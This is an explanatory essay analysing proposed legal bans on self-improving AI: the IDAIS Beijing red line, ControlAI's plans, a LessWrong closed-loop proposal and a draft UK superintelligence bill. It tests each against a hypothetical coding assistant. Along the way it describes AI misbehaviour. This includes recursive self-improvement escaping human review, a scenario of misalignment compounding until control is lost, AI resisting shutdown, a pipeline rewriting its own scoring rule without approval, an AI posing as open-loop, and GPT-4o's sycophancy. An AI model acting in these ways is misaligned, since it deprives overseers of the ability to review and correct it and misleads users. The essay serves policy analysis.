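# Continual learning, persistent memory and self-editing agents under proposed bans on self-modifying AI

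## What can change in an AI system after release

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and its developers usually create it by training it on data rather than writing its rules by hand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. It defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Many models, systems and agents keep changing after release, and some make part of the change themselves.

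Several proposals, including a red line that scientists drew up at a meeting in Beijing, would forbid AI systems from improving themselves. The effect of such a ban depends on which parts of a system can change. A coding assistant that reads a programmer's files, writes code and runs it, for example, might change in three ways. Its operator, the company that runs it and can change or stop it, might retrain the model overnight on the day's sessions, which changes the weights. The assistant might also save notes on each project in a memory store as it works, and occasionally edit its own instructions, which are part of the scaffold. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), written for LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, makes nearly the same division but calls the parts model, context and harness.

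### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. After a long first round of training on a broad body of data, developers continue training the model in two ways. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specific body of data. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both steps for ChatGPT: fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on scores that reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and to the user's liking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

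Each night, the coding assistant's operator might gather the day's suggestions, give higher scores to those that programmers kept than to those they threw away, and adjust the weights accordingly. It would then save the result as a checkpoint, a version of the weights at one moment in training, test it against the previous one and put it into service in the morning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar cycle at the code editor Cursor that takes only hours. That pace is unusual. Other providers typically make one named release every few months, according to Jain (2025) in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

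Retraining takes data, computing power and a good deal of testing, because a model that learns one thing can lose another, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) say that frequent updates to the weights remain hard partly because of catastrophic forgetting, unstable training and a declining ability to learn anything further. The new weights stay in place until the operator replaces them, and they apply to every user who gets that checkpoint. An operator could in theory train a small add-on to the weights for each user, but Chase says that in practice developers mostly train for the product as a whole.

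In April 2025, OpenAI had to reverse such a change to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out an update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear to staff that something was wrong. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Late that night staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. They had to restore the whole model because there was no obvious single part to remove. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem together.

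### The memory store

A model can also use text it never trained on, without any change to its weights. Its context is the text it receives for one task or session, such as a programmer's request, the open files and the output of the last command. The context is lost when the session ends, but a memory store can keep notes or records outside the weights, and the surrounding software adds them to the context in later sessions.

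Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, begins each session with a fresh context but carries knowledge between sessions in plain text files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, programmers write some of these files, with coding standards and similar rules, and the agent writes others, with build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. This note-taking is on by default, and the agent keeps what it judges would be useful in a future conversation. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, at the start of each conversation, and the agent opens more detailed files as it needs them.

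Suppose the assistant in the running example cannot get the tests to pass because a local database is not running. The programmer points this out, and the assistant saves a one-line note. The note uses almost no resources apart from the room it takes up in later contexts, and it lasts until someone deletes it. In Claude Code, it would affect one project on one machine, and the user could open the file and delete it. Some memory stores are less private. Chase describes products that keep one for a whole team or company, and agents that keep a single evolving store of their own.

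A skill library is a memory store that holds reusable procedures or code, and adding to one starts to resemble training. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies a coding agent that turns feedback on its repairs into written skills and retrieves them for later tasks. The model's weights stay frozen. A repair rule learned from one family of bugs may later enter the agent's prompts for a different family, so the study also measures the effects on other families.

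Continual learning is learning that continues after release, from data the system encounters in use, and persists. Researchers long used the term to mean repeatedly updating one model's weights. Dorovatas and colleagues now want to combine weight updates with stored notes. They argue that notes alone are not enough, because very long contexts are slow and degrade performance, and because a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or its users' needs. They propose an agent that learns quickly by adding to a long-term memory and only occasionally trains on that memory to distil what is useful into its weights. Under this design, a lesson could start as a line in memory that anyone can delete and later be trained into the weights, after which deleting the line would not remove the lesson.

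### The scaffold

The scaffold is the prompts, tools and code that turn a model into an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the usual parts of a scaffold: the system prompt, the code that routes the model's requests to tools such as file access, and the code that converts the model's reply into an answer in the required format. The scaffold is separate from the model's weights, and an agent that can write code can often rewrite it.

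The coding assistant might add a rule to its instructions that it must run the tests before it reports a task as finished, and then write a script to run them. That edit takes only a few lines of text, while a systematic search for a better scaffold takes more work. In one method that Chase describes, an agent works through a large set of tasks, and a coding agent then reads the logs and suggests changes to the scaffold's code. An edit stays in force until someone reverses it, which is easy if the team uses version control, software that keeps every past state of a program. A change to one team's instruction file affects only that team, but a change to the shared part of the product reaches everyone, as the Sunday-night edit to ChatGPT's system prompt did.

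The boundary between memory store and scaffold is not sharp. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code user can ask the agent to add a line to the instruction file, which people normally write. Chase classes that file as context rather than part of the harness, although the added line may govern the agent's behaviour in every session. A statute that restricted changes to scaffolds but not to notes would have to classify such a file as one or the other.

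### Recursive self-improvement

The worry behind the proposed bans is recursive self-improvement, a process larger than any single edit, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the important distinction between a gain in the capacity to improve and a gain at some task. The line about the database makes the assistant better at a task. If the assistant instead learned to write better training code, and the operator used that code to train a successor that wrote better training code again, the improvement would be recursive.

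The self-improvement loop can extend beyond a single program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as AI repeatedly helping with its own research and development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that many agents, people and automatic tests can take part, and that a growing share of AI labour does not by itself show that a sustained loop exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it more narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. A ban using the broader definition might cover AI companies that already use their models to build the next ones, while a ban using the narrower one would not yet cover anything, according to Anthropic's account of June 2026.

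People who want to ban AI self-improvement think forbidding it is safer than trying to inspect it once it is under way, because a system that gets better at improving itself could produce changes faster than reviewers can read and test them. Anthropic already reports a mild form of this problem. As of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and human code review had become a bottleneck. If reviewers fall behind, faults can pass from one generation of models to the next. In a bad scenario Anthropic describes, the rare misalignment of present models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend, compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that some prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, see AI that copies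 and improves itself unaided as a danger to humanity's survival.

Not everyone accepts that AI could soon start improving itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa takes the figures on AI-written code as a sign of a helpful technology, not of "a great leap". He has a point about that evidence, since Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that bounded self-refinement, which converges and which people can evaluate, is already industrial practice. It finds that open-ended improvement is still limited by the need for outside checks, the decay of models trained on their own output, and the supply of computing power. Anthropic asks for the option to slow or pause frontier development,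 which is much less than a ban.

### Two questions for any rule

Every useful assistant adapts, so a rule against self-improvement must say which adaptation it forbids. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the general case as a formula:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Here Π is the agent system with its model, context, tools and control flow, τ is the record of what it did on a task, r is the feedback it received, and Π′ is the system afterwards. The formula covers both the line about the database and a rewritten training program. Self-modification means a lasting change to a system's weights, memory or scaffold that the system itself produces or triggers. This definition also covers both changes, so a flat ban on self-modification would forbid both.

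A check on the weights alone may miss important changes in what an agent can do. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools let the hands do more without making them more dexterous. In one of their examples, an agent writes a script that isolates tests and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it try repairs it previously had no way to check. If they are right, freezing the model eventually limits what the agent can do, but the agent's behaviour can still change before it reaches that limit. This is still a hypothesis, and they have not run the experiment they propose to test it, which would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold.

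Two questions help to sort the cases, and the first is who decides on a change. Gao and colleagues define self-evolution by "the locus of autonomy". In a traditional pipeline, engineers choose the data and schedule the updates, whereas a self-evolving agent learns on its own initiative. A change is system-directed if the AI system decides its content and timing, and operator-approved if a responsible person has approved it before it takes effect. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, borrows a taxonomy that includes an intermediate case. In it, people either review each update, keep oversight and control over deployment while the improvement itself runs automatically, or take no part. The coding assistant's notes are system-directed. Its overnight retraining could fall under any of these headings, depending on who, if anyone, looks at the new checkpoint before customers get it.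 Approval does not guarantee a good result. OpenAI approved its April update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The other question is whether the change makes the system more capable. Capability growth is a lasting increase in what a system can do, as opposed to a better fit to a user, a task or new facts. The line about the database looks like better fit, but enough such lines may add up to capability growth. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights and an external memory that it filled from task results and corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed collection. Across the study, memory turned 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks into successes. This could count as a new ability or as a better fit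 to the job. Knowing who decided on a change doesn't settle the question either, since an operator can approve a retraining that makes a model far stronger, and an assistant can decide by itself to remember that a team indents its code with two spaces.

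## Three short proposals to forbid self-improvement

Three of the proposed bans are short enough to read almost word by word. The first is the red line from Beijing. The second is a condition in a plan by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The third is a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. None was written as a statute, so it is understandable that they leave legal details open, but a legislator who borrowed their wording would have to decide what it covers. The coding assistant, with its notes, editable instructions and overnight retraining, is a good test case.

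### The Beijing red line

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. Their second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 technical and governance experts were behind the resulting statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that on the second day they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm.

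IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines, on self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Under the self-improvement line, an AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A further sentence extends this to exact copies and to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The signatories also asked for methods to operationalise the lines before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them, so they knew the wording was not yet ready to apply.

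Taken literally, "be able to" forbids an ability rather than an act. If the coding assistant's software lets it rewrite its own instructions without approval, the assistant violates the line the day it ships, even if it never changes them. If the line forbids only the act, the assistant complies until its first unapproved edit. Both readings have textual support. On power seeking, the signatories wrote that no system should "take actions" to gain undue influence, so they could have used similar wording for self-improvement and chose not to. The organisers' account also describes a ban on developing systems that "can" autonomously improve. But the line on deception mentions a system's "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines, which makes sense only if crossing a line is an act.

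The ability reading is more natural, and it is workable because what an agent is able to do depends partly on its permissions. A model can change its instructions only if the file containing them is writable. An operator could therefore comply by building the approval into the software, so that no edit takes effect until a person confirms it. The signatories would require developers to demonstrate in advance, through evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. For a locked file, developers would have to show that the agent cannot get round the lock.

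"Improve" is harder to interpret because the signatories did not define it. The closest they came was the phrase about similar or greater abilities, but that applies to new systems an AI creates, not to changes in an existing one. If improvement means greater abilities, the assistant's note about the local database probably doesn't count, but a better training program does. If it means any change that makes the system work better, the note counts too, because the assistant wrote it to stop failing.

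It is also unclear whether to judge a change by its aim or by its result. OpenAI meant its GPT-4o update as an improvement but had to withdraw it. If a system had made the same change to itself, that would have been a failed attempt at self-improvement. A rule based only on results would allow it, although the signatories surely wanted to prevent unapproved changes that go wrong.

The word "itself" refers to "AI system", which usually means more than the model, so the red line would also cover the memory store and the scaffold. For enforcement, however, the signatories asked governments to register "AI models and training runs" above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Such a register would record a large training run but not a new rule in an agent's instructions. An assistant could therefore break the red line by rewriting its scaffold every night, and the register would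 not show it.

The word "itself" also doesn't obviously cover two systems that improve each other. If one assistant retrains a second and the second retrains the first, neither has improved itself. The sentence about creating new systems closes part of this gap if a retrained assistant counts as new. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a short paper on automating AI research, closes more of it by forbidding any system to improve "itself or other AI systems" without human involvement.

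On a strict reading of "approval and assistance", people must supply both, so the line forbids a change that someone approves but does not help to make. Suppose that overnight retraining runs by itself and an engineer presses a button in the morning to put the new checkpoint into service. She has approved the change. Whether she has assisted depends on how far back one looks, because she may have built the pipeline last year. On a looser reading, the line forbids only changes that lack both, so a system could improve itself without anyone's approval as long as someone helped. The signatories can hardly have meant that. But under the strict reading, as automation advances, a change can become forbidden simply because it no longer needs human help, however carefully people review it.

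The approval must also be "explicit". Claude Code saves notes by default, so a user may never have approved any particular note, or even the practice of saving them. A user who deliberately switches such a feature on arguably gives standing approval, given once for a class of future changes within stated limits. The red line does not specify whether standing approval counts, or whether the approving human is the user, the operator or a regulator. A year after the Beijing meeting, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* still described the criteria for meaningful approval as unclear, and a British bill of 2026 has had to define its own approval test.

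### ControlAI and "found systems"

*A Narrow Path*, published by ControlAI in October 2024, proposes a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for at least 20 years. Its first phase, Phase 0, has four conditions: AIs must not improve AIs, be able to break out of their environment, be "unbounded" (roughly, have capabilities that nobody can predict), or reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

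The condition "No AIs improving AIs" is meant to keep any recursive self-improvement slow enough for people to supervise, and to stop a determined group from using AI to break through the other limits. ControlAI's plan denies AIs a "major role" in research or development that improves AIs, but a model may still write trivial functions, and the programming tool GitHub Copilot may still correct typos. The plan forbids a language model from training itself by optimising its own parameters.

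A critic of the plan objected that same month that this boundary would prove either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. One example was a function that searches for good hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. The critic would call this function trivial, although its whole purpose is to train a better model. Another example was a programmer who lets Copilot draft a function and then edits the draft. She could often have written it herself more slowly, and it is unclear how much time Copilot must save before its contribution counts as major. AI companies would push for the loosest reading, because the condition interferes with their everyday research.

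The critic, who held the view only "semi-weakly", also doubted that the condition was needed, arguing that the chance of an accidental explosion in capabilities is controversial and that other measures would deal better with malicious groups. A plan that kept most of the other conditions but would burden developers less seemed better to the critic.

The plan's reply asked whether the critic still found the condition too onerous after reading the policy that enforces it. That policy prohibits only "found systems", defined as AI systems found by mathematical optimisation, as opposed to AIs or any other code written by people. According to the reply, the prohibition therefore affects a very small subset of AI activity and leaves most innocuous software alone.

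The reply was a question about whether the definition covered nearly all useful AI systems of the day, including ChatGPT, since they run on weights found by methods such as gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. If the definition did cover these systems, the condition was, according to the reply, "still fairly onerous".

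The rejoinder is clearly right about ChatGPT, because no person writes a model's weights. It is also right that the definition spares payroll programs, web browsers and most other software. But the critic was worried about Copilot and similar tools, which run on trained models and so are found systems. The definition changes nothing for those tools, and whether the ban covers them still depends on what counts as a major role.

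The definition has a different problem with text that a model writes. It contrasts what people write with what optimisation finds, and the assistant's note about the database fits neither category. No person wrote the note, so the exemption for human work does not cover it. No optimisation process found it either, at least not in the way gradient descent finds weights, because the assistant produced a sentence and saved it. The same is true of a rule that the assistant adds to its own prompt, and of the large share of code at AI companies that models now write.

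One could treat the note as part of the assistant, whose weights were found by optimisation. Every note that helps the assistant is then a found system improving a found system, so the ban covers ordinary note-taking unless the improvement is too small to matter. Or one could treat the note as a separate system, in which case a model can rewrite its memory store and prompts indefinitely without ever changing a found system.

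Whether the definition covers a piece of text would also depend on how the text was produced. A program might generate 500 versions of an instruction, score each on a set of test tasks and keep the best. That is a search for the highest score, so the winning instruction counts as a found object if any text does. The definition would probably not cover the same instruction if the assistant wrote it at the first attempt, and certainly would not if a programmer typed it in, even though the assistant would behave identically in all three cases.

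ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, changes the earlier wording. It would prohibit AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The phrase about human authorship used to limit the ban, but "particularly" makes it only an emphasis, so systems that people wrote by hand seem to be covered again. It is also unclear whether "those" refers to the systems doing the improving or the systems being improved. Elsewhere the submission proposes a ban on "autonomous self-improvement", which suggests that supervised improvement is acceptable, but the prohibition on AIs improving AIs has no exception for supervision or approval.

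The same submission has a more promising idea in its licensing scheme. A developer who builds an application on a licensed model would need a licence for it, and the scheme would check that modified models still comply, particularly when their capabilities have grown. New applications would be approved automatically if they closely resemble licensed ones and have no significant upgrade in capability. This separates minor from major changes by what the system can do afterwards, regardless of who or what wrote them. ControlAI does not explain how to measure a significant upgrade, but capability is at least the right thing to measure if the fear is that it will run away.

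ControlAI's later *The Direct Institutional Plan* would ban precursors of superintelligence "such as automated AI research". Writing a note about a database is not research in any ordinary sense, so this wording would leave most of what the coding assistant does for its users legal. The ban would still need a threshold for how much of the research an AI may do, which was the critic's complaint about the "major role".

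### Closed-loop AI

The assistant's note is easy to classify under a rule about feedback. The LessWrong post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* borrows its terms from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes on target. In an open-loop system, the inputs do not depend on the outputs. A closed-loop system receives its outputs back as input, so it can observe how well its actions worked and adjust. The post gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips. If an open-loop machine falls behind its target, it stays behind until someone improves it, while a closed-loop machine with suitable circuits can detect the shortfall and improve itself.

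The author argues that an open-loop AI needs somebody to make it better, so a person has a chance to judge whether each change is a good idea. A closed-loop AI removes that chance. The author compares it to a nuclear "dead hand", a device that launches missiles without a final human decision. The proposal is to restrict the right to build AI that can modify its behaviour without going through a training process with a human in the loop. The restriction would probably be a moratorium, aimed especially at AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. The author guesses, without giving a calculation, that this would make the world "perhaps" 20% safer.

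The author then lists five problems with the idea:

- No system is truly open-loop, because everything in the physical world is exposed to some feedback.
- Someone can easily build a closed-loop system by joining two or more open-loop ones.
- A system can look open at one level and be closed at another. A language model may never modify its weights and still use memory or context to modify its behaviour.
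- A closed-loop AI can pass for an open-loop one until it is too late to control it.
- People will go on improving open-loop AIs, which can become dangerous that way too.

The point about memory is the strongest objection to a ban that covers only weights. An inspector who compared the coding assistant's checkpoints from nine and five would find no difference, although by five the assistant has read its own note and starts the local database before it runs the tests. The proposal's wording covers behaviour, so it applies to the note. But it also applies to every product with a memory, and has no exemption for the harmless ones.

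The wording also deals poorly with human involvement. The assistant wrote its note after a programmer told it what was wrong, so a human was involved, but she had no training process to take part in. Read literally, the proposal would restrict the assistant's change despite her involvement, but would permit an overnight retraining that altered far more, as long as someone supervised it.

Other forum users questioned the breadth of the idea. One pointed out that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and advanced heating systems work on the same principle. Engineers already cap how far and how fast these controllers may move any setting, and the commenter thought lawmakers should start from that experience. Such caps are a useful precedent for permitting adaptation within limits, though it is much easier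 to specify limits for a valve than for what an agent may write in its instructions.

A proposed amendment would narrow the definition so that the loop closes only when a system receives both its own output and an evaluation of how well that output served some objective. This would exempt ordinary conversation, where a chatbot feeds each word it generates back into its context without such an evaluation. It would still cover a coding assistant that runs tests, reads which ones failed and tries again. The assistant often does this within a single session and without any lasting change, so even the narrower definition would cover behaviour that is not self-modification.

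When asked about models with no memory and a short context, the author agreed that they are open-loop "in a sense" but added that some systems are more closed than others, depending on how much information returns as input and how extensively the system uses it. A moratorium either covers a system or doesn't, so if feedback comes in degrees, someone has to choose the degree at which the moratorium applies. The author's fallback was to minimise the feedback that AI is allowed to respond to. When another commenter complained that the proposal achieves safety mainly by crippling the technology, the author agreed and replied that most AI safety policies do the same.

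The most helpful comment for a lawmaker separates two loops that the post treats as one. In a "utility loop", a system gets better at a job people chose, using a training method people designed. A chatbot might have its answers checked against trusted sources and learn from the corrections, or a fleet of robots might rehearse its tasks in simulation. In an "intelligence loop", the search is for a new arrangement of the network that learns better in general. The commenter expected people to run both, and called it "criminally bad" to give an AI spare hardware and tell it to make money by running children of itself. The distinction is close to the one between better fit and capability growth, but a loop that stays within its assigned job can still produce a very capable machine, and the commenter expected robots in the utility loop to go well past human performance.

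### What remains undefined

All three texts need a measure of improvement, but none supplies one. A usable measure would have to specify which abilities count, how large a gain matters and the date from which to measure it. If each day's notes are compared only with the day before, every change might look insignificant, even if the notes add up to a large gain. Comparing the system with its first release would catch the accumulated gain, but it would not show which of several hundred notes had caused it, or which one should have gone to a person for approval.

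The proposals also don't define where the system ends. IDAIS wrote "itself", ControlAI wrote "AIs", and the LessWrong author conceded that open parts can add up to a closed whole. An operator who wanted to avoid any of these rules could keep the model, the notes and the program that edits the prompts as separate products, perhaps from separate companies, and claim that none of them changes itself.

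Finally, someone has to decide whose involvement counts. The programmer prompted the assistant's note by mentioning the database, but never saw the note. The engineer who approves the morning's checkpoint sees test scores for the new weights but may not know the note exists.

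## Two bills of 2026 against superintelligence

ControlAI later turned its ideas into a bill for the United Kingdom with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026. Both bills would ban superintelligence outright. The British bill also restricts particular ways of improving AI systems, whereas the American one mostly restricts what a system can do.

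### The British bill in Parliament

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a ten minute rule motion, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

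Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, which this one lacks. On the day of the speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were open only to narrower measures on national security. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government answered that a ban is not the right approach. In October the AI minister, Narayan, announced stronger cyber defences for government and a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026).

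The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by a different MP. If that was the first, Sobel's bill had not been debated. By 1 December Burnham himself was warning of AI that improves itself without human direction, but the remedy he proposed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* was an international agreement on four guardrails.

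ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, has 42 clauses. It differs from the September text in at least one word. The definition of superintelligence in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". The change makes no legal difference, but it suggests that someone revised the text over the summer, perhaps in other places too. The May draft certainly needed revision; for example, its definition of autonomy refers to its own subsection where it must mean the previous one.

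### Who and what the draft covers

Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour, in response to inputs or changes around it, "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". Under this definition, adaptability makes a system AI but is not evidence that it is dangerous. The definition is broad enough to cover both the coding assistant, which learns from its notes, and a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory, since no developer specified the chatbot's answer to every question. It probably excludes a payroll program. The clause therefore determines which products the bill could affect, but it doesn't distinguish systems that learn after release from those that don't.

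Clause 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can displace, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not include self-improvement, which Sobel put first in his speech.

No ordinary coding assistant comes close to this, but one could still fall under the bill through what the draft calls precursors. These are computing power, which suppliers would have to track and report; "skills", meaning dangerous capabilities; and "accelerants", meaning research aims that would bring superintelligence closer. An operator can therefore come under the bill through either an activity or a gain in capability.

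### The activity: research with "material autonomy"

Clause 6 requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research and development as an accelerant. The draft defines it as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out such research "to a substantial extent". Its examples include training, testing and optimising AI systems or their components, generating data or training signals to improve them, and modifying their "feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms".

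Ordinary products already do some of this. If the coding assistant's operator has a model score the day's suggestions before the overnight retraining, that model generates training signals. If the assistant adds a rule about running tests to its instructions, it has arguably modified a self-correction mechanism. The draft doesn't define "components", which could include the memory store and the scaffold as well as the weights. The list of examples therefore doesn't exempt routine adaptation, and much depends on the meaning of "material autonomy".

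An AI system acts with material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage of direction or design". A company could therefore let a model propose every experiment, as long as a person approved the plan before each stage.

Clause 6 is clearer than the Beijing red line, which required "approval and assistance" and so left open whether people must also help. Under clause 6, either approval or a specification written beforehand is enough. Its timing is stricter, though, because it requires approval of the method before the work. The engineer who checks the new weights in the morning and puts them into service has approved a result, so her decision would not help the operator unless someone had also settled the training recipe in advance.

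Someone has usually approved the training, but the draft does not define a "material stage". If each night's training run is a stage, a person must approve every run, and an operator whose system learned continuously could hardly comply. The words "direction or design" support a more lenient reading. Running the same recipe on new data involves no new direction or design, so one approval could cover every night until the recipe changes. This is the better reading, because otherwise the drafters had no reason to include those words. Under this reading, if the training pipeline rewrote its own scoring rule to reward shorter answers, a new stage would begin without approval.

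The draft is weaker on who may approve. Any "natural person" can, even one who is not independent, qualified or attentive. Clause 5 handles a similar problem better, because its test for whether an AI system can do something dangerous independently disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Clause 6 lacks those words, and a court might infer from the difference that perfunctory approval counts. An operator could then satisfy the test by paying someone to approve everything without review. Copying the phrase from clause 5 into clause 6 would fix most of this.

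Clause 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant. The wording is awkward because an accelerant is an objective, not an activity. An operator could argue that its objective was a better coding assistant and that any automated research was incidental. Clause 7, which contains the bill's main offences, partly blocks this argument for charges of intentional wrongdoing. Under that clause, it is no defence that the work was supposed to bring benefits or was an adjunct to research for other purposes, but clause 14 has no equivalent provision.

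### The gain: a "material improvement"

The other trigger depends on what a system can do, whoever made the change. Clause 5 lists four skills:

- breaking into computer systems without authorisation
- manipulating people into acts that seriously harm them or others
- obtaining enough money, credit or revenue to acquire infrastructure or staff
- developing or procuring high-risk technology, such as biological weapons

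Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction.

Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against a "material improvement" in these skills. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" for the skill, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. "Meaningful" is not much more precise than "material", but the definition specifies whose judgement matters. The Home Secretary may add tests and thresholds, which a court would treat as evidence but not conclusive proof.

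Like the three short proposals, the clause gives no starting point for the comparison. If a coding model gets slightly better at finding security holes every night, an expert could reasonably call the increase meaningful or not, depending on which earlier version she compared it with. The statistical limits on measuring any improvement are a separate problem.

The drafting also leaves a gap, because clause 13 defines a material improvement only "for the purposes of this section". Clauses 7 and 8, which carry possible prison sentences, use the same term but refer to clause 5, which defines the skills but not the improvement. A court would probably borrow the expert test from clause 13, but a criminal offence should not depend on whether it does.

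Clause 7 creates two main offences. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Facilitating includes any accelerant and any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a listed skill. The second is acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing these things. Makers of ordinary products are more at risk from the recklessness offence, since few companies set out to make their products better at breaking into systems.

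To prove recklessness under clause 8, a prosecutor must show a substantial risk that the activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence. The prosecutor must also show that the person failed to give that risk due consideration, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. If the activities led to a material improvement in a listed skill, or are materially connected with one, the draft presumes that the substantial risk existed, so the prosecutor has to prove only the person's conduct. Ignoring a prescribed precaution connected with the risk is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

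Suppose that after three months of overnight retraining, the coding assistant can break into a company's network by itself, which it could not do at release. The operator did not intend this. It rewarded suggestions that programmers kept, and some of what the model learned about fixing security holes also helped it to exploit them. The draft covers such cases by requiring the prescribed precautions to address abilities that are likely to produce "transferable gains" in a listed skill. An expert would surely call the increase meaningful, so the presumption would apply. The operator's defence would then be that it had considered the risk, tested for it and acted on the results. This seems a sensible incentive, but the operator must guess how much testing a court will find reasonable.

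The two triggers are independent, as four changes to a coding model illustrate:

| Change | Automated AI research? | Gain in a listed skill? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves a note about the local database | Probably not, because the contribution is trivial | No |
| The operator retrains the weights overnight by a recipe its engineers approved | No, on the lenient reading of "stage" | Possibly, if better coding brings better hacking |
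| The training pipeline rewrites its own scoring rule without approval | Probably | Only if a listed skill improves |
| Engineers train a model to break into networks and choose every exercise themselves | No | Yes, and under clause 7 the attempt is enough |

An individual who commits an offence under clause 7 faces up to life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must order the forfeiture of relevant weights, data and code. Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research under clause 14. Failing to take a prescribed precaution carries only a fine when charged on its own. A person who continues an offence commits it again each day, so someone running an unlawful retraining pipeline could commit many offences before anyone noticed.

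### What could exempt a routine update

The draft does not expressly exempt bug fixes, personalisation or regular retraining, so a lawyer for the coding assistant's operator would have to find an exemption in its other wording.

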